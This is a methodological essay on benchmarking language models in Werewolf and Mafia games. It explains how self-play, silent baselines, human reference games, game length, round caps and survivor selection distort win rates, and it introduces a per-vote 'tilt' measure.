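In self-play, A plays both sides, so the result, $b+h_A-v_A$, combines three unknowns. If the werewolves win 70% of games, the rules may favour them, the model may be good at playing werewolves, or it may be bad at playing villagers. Playing more games makes the 70% estimate more precise but can't separate these explanations.

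Testing many models doesn't fully solve the problem either. If we add 1 to every model's strength as a werewolf and subtract 1 from $b$, the equation predicts the same results. We can therefore measure the advantage that the rules give a side only relative to a chosen set of players, such as random players, experienced people or a particular language model.

Cross-play holds some of these quantities fixed. In the tournament of He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of games against GPT-5-mini's own villagers, but 89% against villagers played by the nine other models. The werewolves and the rules were the same in both settings, so the villagers must account for the difference. The two win rates are about −0.5 and 2.1 in log-odds, so GPT-5-mini's villagers were stronger than the other models' villagers by roughly 2.6, or about 450 Elo points. This is consistent with the day votes,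 where GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its votes as a villager against a werewolf, compared with 16% to 37% for the four smallest models.

Chance doesn't explain the gap between 89% and 37%. The schedule gave each model 27 games as the werewolves, so the 89% has an interval of about 72% to 96%. The 37% comes from 60 games and has an interval of 26% to 49%. Each figure shows how GPT-5-mini's werewolves do against particular villagers, not their true strength.

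Self-play win rates can also change when the model stays the same. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide from the records of ten of its own games. Giving the guide only to the werewolves raised their win rate from 37% to 67%, and giving it only to the villagers raised theirs from 63% to 72%. GPT-5-mini could play the werewolves much better than it did without the guide, so the original 37% was not a limit set by the rules.

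### Playing the same game without discussion

A silent reference game keeps the models, roles and rules but removes the discussion, so the difference in win rate between the two versions shows what talking contributes. The comparison works best with matched deals, where each game is repeated with the same roles and seats so that only the discussion changes.

He and colleagues played 270 matched deals of Werewolf, with different models on the two sides. In the first version, the players discussed before voting. In the second, they didn't, and He and colleagues also removed discussion from the rules the models read. In the third, each player wrote private reasoning at the point where it would have spoken.

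| Condition | Werewolves' win rate | GPT-5-mini villagers' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 56% | 96% |
| No discussion | 73% | 30% |
| Private reasoning instead | 69% | 22% |

Discussion helped the villagers. Without it, the werewolves won 17 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of only about eight points either way, even when the calculation ignores the matching.

Without discussion, the seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, because it could use its own checks. The other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as the 41% expected from random voting. On the first day of a silent game, a plain villager knows only who died, so it can do little but guess.

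Private reasoning tests whether discussion helped the villagers simply by making each player write more, since a language model often reasons better when it writes before it decides. The werewolves won 69% of games with private reasoning, which is within sampling error of 73%. Hearing the other players, rather than writing more, is what helped the villagers. Huang and Xiao found something similar in their Mafia games, where a private planning turn helped neither of the two groups of agents they tested.

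Still, the 17 points measure the combined effect of everything players say. Discussion lets the seer share its results, lets villagers compare their suspicions, and lets werewolves mislead them. The werewolves may have deceived the villagers in many games and still lost more from discussion than they gained. To measure deception separately, one would have to silence only the werewolves, so that the seer could still announce its results.

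The effect of removing discussion also depends on how much players can learn without it. In Resistance, a game about hidden saboteurs, everyone sees who proposed each team, who voted for it and whether the mission failed. When He and colleagues removed discussion from the game, the saboteurs' win rate rose only from 59% to 70%.

The form of the discussion also matters. Huang and Xiao compared silence with two kinds of talk in nine combinations of group size and mafia size, from 8 to 46 players. When everyone wrote a statement at the same time, the group was better at finding the mafia than a silent group in all nine combinations. When players spoke in turn, the group did better than a silent one in only three combinations and worse in one. With 70 players who each read only eight statements a day, the talking group also did worse than the silent one. Comparison with a silent reference therefore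 measures the value of one way of talking among particular players, not of communication in general.

### Silent groups can do worse than chance

Huang and Xiao's silent groups did worse than chance in six of the nine combinations and never did better. A village that learns nothing can therefore do worse than one that votes at random. Since random voting is not the lowest score a village can reach, we can't treat every result above it as evidence of skill on that basis.

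The largest shortfall was in games with 16 players, five of them mafia. The town won 2.8% of these games, whereas it would have won 14.6% with random elimination. A random first vote hits a mafia member 31% of the time, and the tilt of −0.84 lowers that to about 16%.

Huang and Xiao point to two ways the mafia can use its shared knowledge even in silence. Each morning the players learn who voted for whom, so the mafia can coordinate its votes without speaking. The mafia also chooses who dies at night, and can remove the citizens whose votes threaten it. Huang and Xiao did not run the tests that would distinguish these explanations. Knight's calculation for wolves who all vote for the same villager shows that coordinated voting can be powerful by itself.

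Villages can also do worse than chance when they talk. In He and colleagues' tournament, Qwen3-1.7B cast only 16% of its votes as a villager for a werewolf, compared with 43% for random votes. Part of the gap arises because invalid votes for dead players count as misses.

In games with 46 players, five of them mafia, the town won 70% when everyone made statements simultaneously and 29% in silence. Under random elimination it would have won about 44%. The town's win rate with statements was therefore 41 points above silence but only 26 points above chance. The 41-point gap is the better estimate of what the statements added, because the mafia could also coordinate its votes and choose its victims in the silent games. The 26-point gap measures how far the whole game, with all its sources of information, departed from random elimination.

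Huang and Xiao therefore use chance only as a fixed scale. They measure how far each group tilts from chance, but judge the effect of communication by comparing groups that played matched deals. Random voting isn't a neutral floor, but it can still serve as the scale's zero, which only needs to be fixed. All of these groups used Claude Haiku 4.5, under a rule that the mafia must outnumber the citizens to win, so other models may fall below chance more or less often.

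### People as a reference

Games between people show what win rate the rules produce among players who know the game well. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has the largest collection, recorded on Fanlang, a Chinese online platform. The werewolves won 9,554 of 18,847 games, or 50.69%. With so many games, the margin of error is only 0.7 percentage points.

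These games have different rules from most experiments with language models, so 50% isn't a general human standard for Werewolf. There are nine players: three werewolves, three plain villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter, who can usually shoot another player when eliminated. The moderator doesn't reveal the roles of dead players. The werewolves win once all the plain villagers or all the special roles are out, not when they reach parity.

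This stopping rule can end a game earlier or later than the parity rule would. If the seer, witch and hunter are dead and three villagers face one surviving werewolf, the werewolf has won on Fanlang, but the parity rule would let the game continue because the werewolf is outnumbered. If two special roles and one villager are dead and all three werewolves are alive, the parity rule would end the game at three against three, but on Fanlang it continues.

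The special roles matter at least as much. In a parity game with nine players, three of them wolves, no special roles and a night kill first, the wolves win 96.9% of the time under random voting. The wolves' win rate in human games is 46 points lower, but some of that difference comes from the seer's checks, the witch's potions, the hunter's shot and the stopping rule, so it doesn't measure human skill at detecting lies. Human villagers, witches and hunters did vote better than chance, choosing a werewolf about half the time, compared with three in eight for a random first vote. So an even win rate doesn't mean that the players were guessing.

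Wu and colleagues also had language models play under the Fanlang rules, which makes a fairer comparison. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, some with a separate module trained to plan their moves. Each of three mixtures of models played about 600 games, and the models won between 53% and 81% of their games as werewolves. Because the human reference holds the rules constant, the werewolves' larger share of wins must come from the players. These models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

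A high werewolf win rate need not come from better deception. Wu and colleagues attribute the highest werewolf win rates to GPT-4's caution on the village side, where it hesitated to vote against suspects or use its special powers. In a separate test, people familiar with the game judged only 25% of GPT-3.5's werewolf speeches to be free of obvious errors, such as revealing the speaker's own role. Yet the same version of GPT-3.5 won 53% and 57% of its werewolf games in the two mixtures that included it. Apparently, a werewolf can often give itself away and still win more than half its games if the villagers don't act on it.

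When one person joined eight models, the models' werewolves won 63% to 65% of their games. The human players often suspected them, for example because the werewolves tended to vote together. This suggests that people could notice evidence the models missed, although only 13 people played in the 200 games.

The even result among human players may reflect which rules became popular as well as how people play, because people choose which games to play and a platform has good reason to offer a version that both sides can win. The result is a good reference for models that play by the same rules on Fanlang, but it doesn't show that people would win half their games as werewolves under *Game Arena*'s rules.

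### Matching the reference to the claim

The right reference depends on what a researcher wants to claim. It should share everything with the tested games except the factor in question.

| Claim | Reference | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The day votes find hidden players better than guessing | Random voting, calculated for each vote | The numbers of living players and living wolves |
| A change of rules helps one side | Self-play under the old and new rules | The model, its instructions and every other rule |
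| Discussion helps one side | Matched deals without discussion | The models, roles, seats and special powers |
| One model plays a role better than another | Cross-play against a common set of opponents | The role, the opponents and the rules |
| Models do better or worse than people in a role | Human games | The roster, powers and stopping rule, and opponents of similar strength |
| A game is fair | Games between the players for whom it should be fair | The rules and the players' experience |

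Some claims need two references. If a new model wins more games as a werewolf than people do, cross-play against the same villagers can show whether the model's own play explains the difference. If a village wins more often than a silent one but no more often than one that votes at random, discussion may have helped it without making its votes better than guesses.

A side's win rate alone cannot show that a model deceives better than it detects, whichever reference in the table is used. That claim compares $h_A$ with $v_A$, which have no common zero. A researcher can say that a model ranks second among ten as a werewolf and seventh as a villager, or that its villagers vote no better than chance. In both cases the reader knows what each skill is measured against, which a 70% win rate in self-play leaves unclear.

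## Removing the effect of game length

A small advantage in each vote adds up, so two equally skilled groups can have different win rates just because one played longer games.

### The same skill in short and long games

Suppose a game has one wolf, no special roles and an odd number of players at the first day vote. Suppose also that in every vote, the village's odds of eliminating the wolf are double those of chance. With three players left, the odds by chance are 1 to 2, so the village's are 2 to 2, or 50%. With five left, the odds by chance are 1 to 4, so the village's are 2 to 4, or 33.3%.

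With $n$ players left, the wolf survives a vote with probability $\frac{n-1}{n+1}$. It wins only if it survives every vote, so in a nine-player game its chance is $\frac8{10}\cdot\frac68\cdot\frac46\cdot\frac24=\frac15$. For any odd starting number $n$ of players, the product simplifies to $\frac{2}{n+1}$. Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, gives the corresponding formula for random voting, $\frac{(n-1)!!}{n!!}$, and credits it to Migdał.

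| Players at the first vote | Most votes possible | Village's win rate, random voting | Village's win rate, double odds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 46.7% | 66.7% | 20.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 54.3% | 75.0% | 20.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 59.4% | 80.0% | 20.6 |

The village's skill is the same in every row, but its win rate rises from 50% to 80%. A village that guesses at random in a nine-player game wins more often than one with double odds in a three-player game.

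Subtracting the chance baseline removes most but not all of this effect. The difference in the last column grows from 16.7 to 20.7 points and then levels off. Converting the win rates to log-odds before subtracting makes the problem worse, since the difference then grows from 0.69 with three players to 1.01 with nine. To remove the effect of length, we have to measure skill in each vote instead of in the final result.

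### Tilt

Huang and Xiao do this with tilt, written $\theta$. Let $n_t$ be the number of living players at day vote $t$, $m_t$ the number of hidden players among them, and $q_t$ the probability that the vote eliminates a hidden player. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}(q_t)=\operatorname{logit}\left(\frac{m_t}{n_t}\right)+\theta$$

where logit means log-odds. A random vote has a tilt of zero. A positive tilt means that the group finds hidden players more often than chance would, and a negative tilt means that it finds them less often. Since adding $\theta$ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^\theta$, the village with double odds has a tilt of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in every row of the table.

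Huang and Xiao also report a simpler measure, the number of hits divided by the number expected by chance. This ratio is easier to read, but its maximum depends on how many players and wolves are left. It can reach 9 when one of nine players is a wolf, but only 3 when one of three is. For the village with double odds, the ratio falls from 1.8 with nine players to 1.5 with three, although the village's skill hasn't changed.

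To estimate tilt, researchers record whether each day vote hit a hidden player. They then find the $\theta$ that makes this record of hits and misses most probable. For this formula, that is the value at which the expected number of hits equals the actual number.

For example, suppose a village plays 12 games with five players, one of them a wolf. It votes out the wolf on the first vote in four games and on the second vote in four of the remaining eight, for a total of eight hits in 20 votes. Random voting would give an expected $12\cdot\frac15+8\cdot\frac13\approx5.1$ hits. Doubling the odds of a hit on each vote would give $12\cdot\frac13+8\cdot\frac12=8$, which matches the observed count, so the estimated tilt is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.6, so 20 votes are too few to tell whether the village has double odds or is guessing.

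The method suits Huang and Xiao's games because every day vote eliminates one player and night kills remove only citizens. A group's vote results therefore determine how many players and mafia members remain at each later vote, when the game ends, and whether the group wins.

This doesn't work if a witch can poison a wolf or a hunter can shoot one, because the village can then win despite poor voting. Researchers can still count the living players before each vote and estimate a tilt, but the tilt will describe only the votes and won't predict who wins. Doctors and tied votes cause a smaller problem because they change how many players are alive without killing any wolves. A prediction therefore has to include how often they prevent an elimination.

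### From tilt to win rate

To convert tilt into a win rate, replace the chance of a random hit in the recurrence, $\frac mn$, with

$$q=\frac{e^\theta m}{e^\theta m+n-m}$$

In the eight-player game with two wolves, a night kill first and no special roles, the recurrence with double odds gives $w(3,1)=\frac12$, $w(5,1)=\frac13$, $w(5,2)=\frac57$ and $w(7,2)=\frac{103}{189}$. The wolves win 54.5% of games, compared with 77.1% under random voting. The village has double the odds of chance in every vote, but a researcher who saw only the 54.5% might conclude that the wolves deceive slightly better than the village detects. To win half the games, the village would need about 2.26 times the odds of chance, a tilt of 0.82.

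Huang and Xiao calculated how much the town's win rate changes when tilt moves slightly from zero. The slope is 0.49 with 16 players, three of them mafia, so a tilt of 0.1 adds about 4.9 percentage points. It is 0.66 with 46 players and five mafia, and 0.79 with 100 players and seven mafia. Under the same rules, the recurrence gives a slope of about 0.39 for eight players and two mafia. These slopes apply only near zero tilt, because the win rate changes less with tilt as it approaches 0% or 100%.

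The slope grows with the size of the game because larger games have more votes, but it grows much more slowly than the number of votes. A 100-player game can have 50 votes and a 16-player game only eight, but the slope is only 1.6 times as large. One reason is that the mafia is a smaller share of a large group, so the same tilt adds less to the chance of a hit. At the first vote, a tilt of 0.1 adds about 1.5 percentage points with three mafia members among 16 players, but only 0.7 points with seven among 100.

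### Huang and Xiao's experiment

Huang and Xiao used tilt to compare ways of speaking across 7,416 games with groups of 8 to 100 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Before each vote, the players made statements of up to 80 words simultaneously, spoke in turn around a circle starting from a random seat, or said nothing. Most games belonged to series of up to 60 games, and the agents kept rewriting their strategy notes over each series.

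Simultaneous statements had a higher tilt than silence in all nine settings, which ranged from 8 to 46 players. The difference was between 0.35 and 1.05. Speaking in turn was less useful than simultaneous statements, with a lower tilt in seven settings. A software fault had caused some agents to lose part of their memory in 549 games, but when Huang and Xiao excluded these games, the comparison with silence had the same result in all nine settings.

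At 46 players, the difference in tilt was 0.62 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.81). Multiplying this by the game's slope of 0.66 gives 41 percentage points, which matches the gap between the town's win rates of 70% with simultaneous statements and 29% in silence.

That gap would be smaller in a shorter game. The same difference in tilt produces a gap of about 30 points with 16 players and three mafia members, but about 24 points with eight players and two mafia members. A researcher who compared only win rates could conclude that discussion helps large groups more than small ones, even if it improved each vote equally.

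Tilt removes the effect of having more votes, but it doesn't make all games equivalent. With 16 players, simultaneous statements raised tilt by 0.35 when two players were mafia and by 1.05 when four were. Silent groups voted much worse as the mafia grew, while groups that made simultaneous statements voted only slightly worse. A correction for length should leave this difference in place because it comes from how the groups voted.

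### When tilt and wins disagree

With 70 players, six of them mafia, the full set of statements would not fit in an agent's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. So Huang and Xiao gave each player a random sample of eight or twelve statements a day. They compared these groups with a silent group, running 40 games for each group.

| Statements read each day | Town's wins in 40 games | Tilt (95% interval) | Town's win rate predicted from tilt |
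|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | −0.07 (−0.25 to 0.12) | 41% |
| 8 | 10 | −0.54 (−0.81 to −0.30) | 14% |
| 12 | 18 | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.15) | 22% |

The group that read twelve statements won two more games than the silent group, although its tilt was lower. The two extra wins could easily be chance, and the difference in tilt is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to just above zero. The clearer discrepancy is that the twelve-statement group won 18 of its 40 games, while its tilt predicts about nine wins.

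Huang and Xiao attribute this to late votes being more accurate than early ones. In the group that read twelve statements, tilt was −1.27 over the first ten days and 0.13 from day 21 onwards. The late figure could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.59, so the group may not have been better than chance at the end, but it was much better than at the start.

Late votes matter more because fewer chances remain to correct a mistake. The mafia cannot win early, since it must first outnumber the citizens. It can win only in a final period that lasts as many days as there are mafia members at the start. With six mafia members among 70 players, this is the last six of 35 possible days. Huang and Xiao simulated random voting at five group sizes and found that 97–98% of games ended in this period.

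A small example shows how a higher tilt can go with a lower win rate. Two villages play games with nine players, one of them a wolf. Each village has four times the odds of chance in one vote and guesses in the others:

| When the village has four times the odds of chance | Average tilt | Village's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First vote, with nine players | 0.51 | 69.5% |
| Last vote, with three players | 0.39 | 79.7% |

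The first village has the higher average tilt because it uses its advantage in every game, while the second often finds the wolf by luck before the last vote. But the second village wins more often, because quadrupling the odds raises the chance of a hit more with three players (from 33% to 67%) than with nine (from 11% to 33%).

To test their explanation, Huang and Xiao fitted one tilt to the final part of the game and another to the rest. For the group that read twelve statements, the final tilt was 1.33 higher, and the two tilts together predicted a town win rate of 50%, close to the observed 45%. The same change did not explain the results of the group that read eight statements, which won 25% of its games rather than the predicted 14%. Huang and Xiao describe this analysis as exploratory, so their explanation is plausible but needs to be tested on new games.

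A single tilt is therefore a good summary only when a group votes about equally well throughout the game. To check this, researchers can put the tilt into the recurrence and compare the predicted win rate with the observed one. If the two differ, they should report separate tilts for early and late votes. But the difference may also come from something other than voting, such as a doctor's saves.

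Tilt is still useful for comparing games of different lengths. With 46 players, groups that read eight or twelve statements had a higher tilt than silent groups, by 0.23 and 0.39 respectively, although both differences could be due to chance. With 70 players, their tilt was lower than that of silent groups. Huang and Xiao estimate that the effect of reading statements on tilt was about 0.7 lower with 70 players than with 46, whether agents read eight or twelve. They found a similar decline when they compared only days 11 to 20, so the larger game's additional late votes don't fully explain it. However, each 70-player condition used a single series of games, and other series might give different results.

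### Speed of win and days survived

Some researchers measure skill by how quickly a side wins, how large its margin is, or how long a player survives. All three measures depend heavily on the rules.

In the eight-player game with a night kill first and no special roles, the village needs at least two votes to eliminate both wolves and has at most three. Under random voting, the village wins 22.9% of games, and its wins take 2.75 votes on average. Doubling the odds of eliminating a wolf in each vote raises the win rate to 45.5% but only shortens the average win to 2.67 votes.

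The margin of a werewolf win is even less informative. Players leave one at a time, so under the parity rule the werewolves always win with exactly as many players as the village has, however well they played.

The results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues confirm that such measures are poor indicators of skill. Speed and margin of win barely varied across their eight models, even though a rating based on wins in each role separated the strong models from the weak ones. They also tested the key role survival rate, which *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of games in which a given role, such as the seer, survives to the end. This rate was close to one half for most models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that it can penalise good play, because sacrificing an important player is sometimes a team's best way to win.

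Counting days survived can also score a worse outcome above a better one. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* uses the average number of days a model stays alive before it is eliminated or the game ends. By this measure, a villager who survives a two-day victory scores two, which is lower than the three scored by a villager who dies on the third day of a defeat.

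The paper reports that more compliant models, which tended to accommodate others on a questionnaire, survived longer. But the averages ranged only from 2.94 to 3.24 rounds, and the values for compliant and persuasive models overlapped. The werewolves won eight of the ten games in which a person played among them. Every model family survived for less time on average in these games than in a comparison without people, in which the werewolves won 45% of games. Shorter survival could mean that players were eliminated more often on each day, or that the werewolves won sooner. To separate these explanations, researchers could divide a player's eliminations by the number of days it was at risk.

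### Round caps and forced endings

Some experiments stop a game after a fixed number of rounds. The effect on win rates depends on how researchers count the unfinished games.

If the nine-player game with one wolf is stopped after two votes, the village can win in that time, but the wolf can't, because too many villagers are still alive.

| How researchers count unfinished games | Village's win rate, random voting | Village's win rate, double odds |
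|---|---|---|
| No cap, every game finishes | 59.4% | 80.0% |
| As wins for the wolf | 23.8% | 40.0% |
| As half a win for each side | 61.9% | 70.0% |
| Excluded | 100% | 100% |

Counting unfinished games as wins for the wolf makes the village look weak. Excluding them leaves only games that the village won, so even a village that votes at random gets a 100% win rate. Counting them as half a win happens to give almost the right figure for random voting, but it reduces the measured benefit of double odds from 20.6 points to 8.1.

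The same thing happens in larger games. With 46 players, five of them mafia, the mafia can win only on days 19 to 23 under Huang and Xiao's rules. If the games stopped on day 15, the town would have won every finished game.

How much a cap reduces the village's chance of winning also depends on the number of hidden players. In Stock and da Silva's approximation for random elimination, the chance that the whole mafia is already gone grows as a power of the elapsed time, with the number of mafia members as the exponent. Halving the time therefore divides that chance by about four with two mafia members and about 32 with five. The approximation applies only early in the game and when the mafia is a small share of the group.

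A cap on game length does little harm if few games reach it. In the 12-player games of *Tells of a Lying Machine*, the wolves also win if any of them survives to the end of day eight. If every night kill and vote removed someone, the game would end by day five. The day-eight rule can decide a game only if at least seven of the 16 night kills and votes remove no one. If more games are unfinished, researchers can show how much they affect the win rate by counting them all as wins for one side, then for the other. For the 100 games of Agarwal and colleagues, 20 of which had no declared winner, this gives the werewolves a win rate between 70% and 90%.

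Rules that let the village skip a vote can also change its win rate without making its votes more accurate. In a ten-player game with one wolf and no special roles, a village that votes at random and must eliminate someone every day wins 50.8% of games under the parity rule. Brand proves that the village should skip the first vote if the rules allow it. The night kill then leaves nine players, and the odd-even effect raises the village's win rate to 59.4%.

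A skipped or tied vote is neither a hit nor a miss, so researchers should leave it out when they estimate tilt. They should also report how often votes eliminate nobody, because a village whose votes often tie can lose many games even if it usually picks a wolf when it does eliminate someone.

Tilt can also help with capped games, because it uses every vote, including those from unfinished games. In the nine-player example with double odds, tilt is 0.69 with or without the cap. Researchers can use the recurrence to estimate how often the village would have won if the games had continued. This estimate assumes that later votes would have been as accurate as earlier ones, which was not true of the 70-player group that read twelve statements a day. Stopping its games after ten days would have left only the early votes, which had a tilt of −1.27, and the estimated win rate would have been far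 too low.

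## Elimination order and who is left to vote

Every elimination changes both the chance of a lucky hit and the set of players who vote, speak and attract suspicion. Raw accuracy or suspicion can therefore rise from round to round when nobody has learned anything, yet many papers plot these measures by round and interpret a rise as learning. Tilt instead compares each day vote with the chance of a hit at that moment.

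### How the chance rate changes within one game

In the eight-player game with two wolves and a night kill first, seven players are alive at the first vote, and a random elimination hits a wolf 2/7 of the time, or 29%. If the vote removes a villager, the wolves kill another that night, leaving two wolves among five players, and the chance of hitting a wolf at the next vote rises to 40%. If the vote removes a wolf, one wolf remains among five players after the night kill, and the chance drops to 20%. A village that always votes at random therefore seems to become more accurate after eliminating a villager and less accurate after eliminating a wolf.

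Individual votes have a different chance rate, because players rarely vote for themselves. With $n$ living players and $m$ wolves, a villager who picks at random among the others votes for a wolf with probability $\frac{m}{n-1}$ instead of $\frac mn$.

| Day vote | Wolves among living players | Random elimination hits a wolf | A villager's random vote hits a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 7 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
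| Second, after a miss | 2 of 5 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Second, after a hit | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Third | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Villagers who vote at random choose a wolf in 33% of first votes, 43% of second votes and 50% of third votes, averaged over all games that reach each vote. This increase would look like steady learning on a graph.

Plotting only long games gives a different false trend. This game reaches a third vote only if exactly one of the first two votes eliminated a wolf. Among games with random voting that reach a third vote, the second vote eliminates a wolf 56% of the time and the third 33%, so accuracy seems to drop at the end.

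Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of werewolf votes with the same chance rate, 3/8, on every day of the game. That rate is correct for a villager in their nine-player game while everyone is alive, since three of the eight other players are werewolves. If a player on the villagers' side is removed on the first night, the rate rises to 3/7, or 43%, and when three werewolves remain among six survivors it is 3/5, or 60%. They found that the GPT models' accuracy tended to decline over successive days while that of their trained planning module rose. The comparison between models is fair because all of them judged the same human games at the same points. However, neither trend can be taken as a measure of learning until each day's accuracy is compared with the chance rate for that day.

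### Who the night kill leaves behind

The hidden side chooses whom to kill, so later rounds contain the players it spared. If it kills the best detectives first, the village's voting accuracy can fall even while every survivor gets better at spotting the hidden side.

Huang and Xiao found signs of this in their Mafia games. The mafia killed citizens who had voted for one of its members that day more often than it killed other citizens. The risk ratio (the first group's death rate divided by the second's) ranged from 1.10 to 3.26 across 31 sets of games, and in 30 of them its interval lay above 1. In all nine combinations of group size and mafia size, the ratio was highest when players could not talk, perhaps because votes were then the only public sign of what a citizen suspected.

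To see what these ratios mean, suppose 12 citizens are alive and four of them have just voted for a mafia member. If the mafia killed at random, it would kill one of those four 33% of the time. A ratio of 1.10 raises this only to 35%, but a ratio of 3.26 raises it to 62%. The mafia makes this choice every night, so longer games repeat it more often.

Citizens who declared their role in simultaneous statements died at night 1.37 times as often as expected. Detectives who announced themselves died the following night in 40 of 46 cases, 12.6 times the expected number.

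These are associations, so they don't prove that accurate votes caused the deaths. A citizen who argues forcefully might both vote well and attract the mafia's attention.

The night kill may also change how the survivors play. In groups that made simultaneous statements, the share of strategy notes in which agents warned that analysts get killed rose from 27.8% to 73.3% over the series. An agent that heeds this warning may hide its suspicions or vote with the crowd, which would lower its measured accuracy even if its private judgement were no worse.

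The same selection affects comparisons between models in cross-play. A model that the werewolves see as a threat casts many first-day votes but few late ones, and its late votes come only from games where the werewolves left it alive. Its average over all rounds therefore covers a different mix of situations than the average for a model the werewolves ignore.

### Speaking first

Speaking order can also affect who is voted out. When Huang and Xiao's agents spoke in turn, the group voted out the day's first speaker 1.66 times as often as expected if order made no difference (95% interval 1.58 to 1.73). With seven players alive, that ratio would raise the first speaker's risk from 14% to 24% and lower the other six players' risk to about 13% each. When all players wrote their statements simultaneously, the player the program listed first had no extra risk (ratio 1.00).

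When players speak in turn, the first speaker gives everyone else something to discuss. Later speakers named that player in 49% of their statements, compared with 18% when statements were simultaneous. Agreement was a poorer guide to who was in the mafia when players spoke in turn. With either way of speaking, at least three quarters of the votes went to one player on about 13% of days. That player was in the mafia 2.53 times as often as chance would predict after simultaneous statements, but only 1.08 times as often after players spoke in turn. On all other days, the figures were 1.06 for simultaneous statements and 0.82 for speaking in turn.

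Researchers can reduce seat effects by rotating the first speaker or drawing the order at random. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rotate both the first speaker and the first voter each round. A game with three or four votes is too short for every player to take every position, so rotation works best when the program also assigns roles and models to seats at random across games. Rotation also leaves the same neighbours speaking one after the other. Huang and Xiao draw both the starting seat and the direction at random each day, which at least changes who follows whom.

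These methods stop the position effect from favouring a particular model, but they don't remove it from the game. Most first speakers are citizens because most players are. In Huang and Xiao's games, the effect was also stronger for citizens (1.72) than for mafia members (1.25). Speaking in turn can therefore push votes towards the majority side even when seats are random. Measuring this shift requires a version of the game in which players make their statements simultaneously.

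In some games, players influence the speaking order. The sheriff chooses the direction of speaking in *Tells of a Lying Machine*. In WOLF, a benchmark built by Agarwal and colleagues, players bid from 0 to 10 for the chance to speak, and ties tend to go to a player the previous speaker mentioned. A model that bids high will speak early more often, so its position partly results from how it plays. Comparing early and late speakers in such games mixes the effect of position with differences between players who seek to speak early and those who don't.

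### Rising suspicion of werewolves

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that longer interaction helps models detect liars. After each statement in their 100 games, the other players scored how deceptive it seemed. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed around 44–46%. The fitted slope for werewolves was 1.6 percentage points per round, and the intervals for werewolves and villagers did not overlap from the third round onwards.

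The games averaged only 2.6 rounds of voting, so many had ended by the time the gap became clear. At 1.6 points per round, a rise of ten points takes about six rounds. Under WOLF's rules, a game can't reach a fifth vote unless a night kill fails, for example because the doctor saves the target. The end of the curve must therefore come from a small and unusual set of games.

When the other players trust both werewolves, the werewolves can win quickly, and the game drops out of the later averages. The village may hold out longer when players distrust the werewolves, so the games that reach later rounds could be ones where suspicion was higher from the start. Average suspicion of the werewolves would then rise from round to round even if no player ever changed its mind.

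The set of observers also changes. At the end of the game, plain villagers rated werewolves 46.0% suspicious on average, the seer rated them 53.3% and the doctor 58.7%. If these ratings never changed, three villagers, a seer and a doctor would average 50%, the seer and doctor alone would average 56%, and two villagers alone would average 46%. The mix of observers could therefore raise average suspicion by about six points or lower it by four. A rise is plausible in the longest games, because they depend on the doctor's saves and the doctor is the most suspicious observer.

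Day votes also work against the reported rise, because they tend to remove the werewolves who look most suspicious and so lower the average suspicion of those who remain. They remove the most suspicious-looking villagers in the same way, so the villagers' flat average could hide growing suspicion of each surviving villager.

Smoothing is a less likely explanation. WOLF calculates each score as 0.7 times the new judgement plus 0.3 times the previous score. If the starting score is too low, the average will rise over the first few statements. But three statements remove 97% of the initial gap, and players made roughly two statements per round, so this should matter only in the first two rounds.

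The paper's own figures give another reason for caution. All three end-of-game averages are below 62%, which would make sense if only a few long games reached the top of the curve. But the results are also inconsistent in ways that selection can't explain:

- The statistics by role cover 324 statements, although 100 games averaging 32.4 statements would give 3,240. The abstract gives 7,320, and the workshop version by Agarwal and colleagues gives 7,230.
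- The doctor attracts 60.8% suspicion in the statistics by role, more than any other role, but only 44–46% in the trend by round.

Part of the rise could therefore come from which players survive and how the group's composition changes. If the role averages are right, the mix of observers alone couldn't produce all ten points, but there is no such limit on the effect of selecting longer games. The published averages aren't enough to separate these effects from learning.

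The game logs record every judgement, so they could show whether the published rise in suspicion comes from selection, meaning changes in who is left. Agarwal and colleagues state that they have released the logs. A reanalysis should follow the same observer's unsmoothed suspicion scores for the same werewolf over the rounds in which both are alive. If those scores rise by about 1.6 points per round, selection can't be the cause. If they stay flat, the published rise comes from selection. The reanalysis should also plot the first three rounds of the games that reached a fourth. If suspicion in those games was already close to 60% in the first round, long games were different from the beginning.

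Even a real rise would not show that players can act on their suspicion. At the end of the game, plain villagers suspected the seer (53.7%) and the doctor (51.7%) more than they suspected the werewolves (46.0%).

### Survival, identification and voting scores

Several benchmarks use measures that depend on who survives and who votes. *DSGBench* measures key-role survival, how often a player's guesses about roles are correct, and how often its votes succeed at pivotal moments. In the games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, survival was near 0.5 for most models, while all models had identification precision near 0.65 and voting success close to 1.

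The survival figure may be a poor measure of how well a model plays. In the eight-player game with random voting and no special powers, a majority-side player is alive at the end 30% of the time and a werewolf 60% of the time. Averaging one seer, at the majority-side rate, and two werewolves gives 50%. The real games had doctors and tied votes, so the match with 0.5 may be a coincidence, but random players could plausibly get the same score. The figure also depends on how often a model plays each role, because a model that plays more games as a werewolf will survive more often.

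*WereWolf-Plus* (2025) replaces key-role survival with a weighted average of survival and how well the player used its role's powers. This gives a seer some credit for useful checks before it dies. But survival still counts directly, so the score can penalise a seer who reveals a werewolf and dies as a result.

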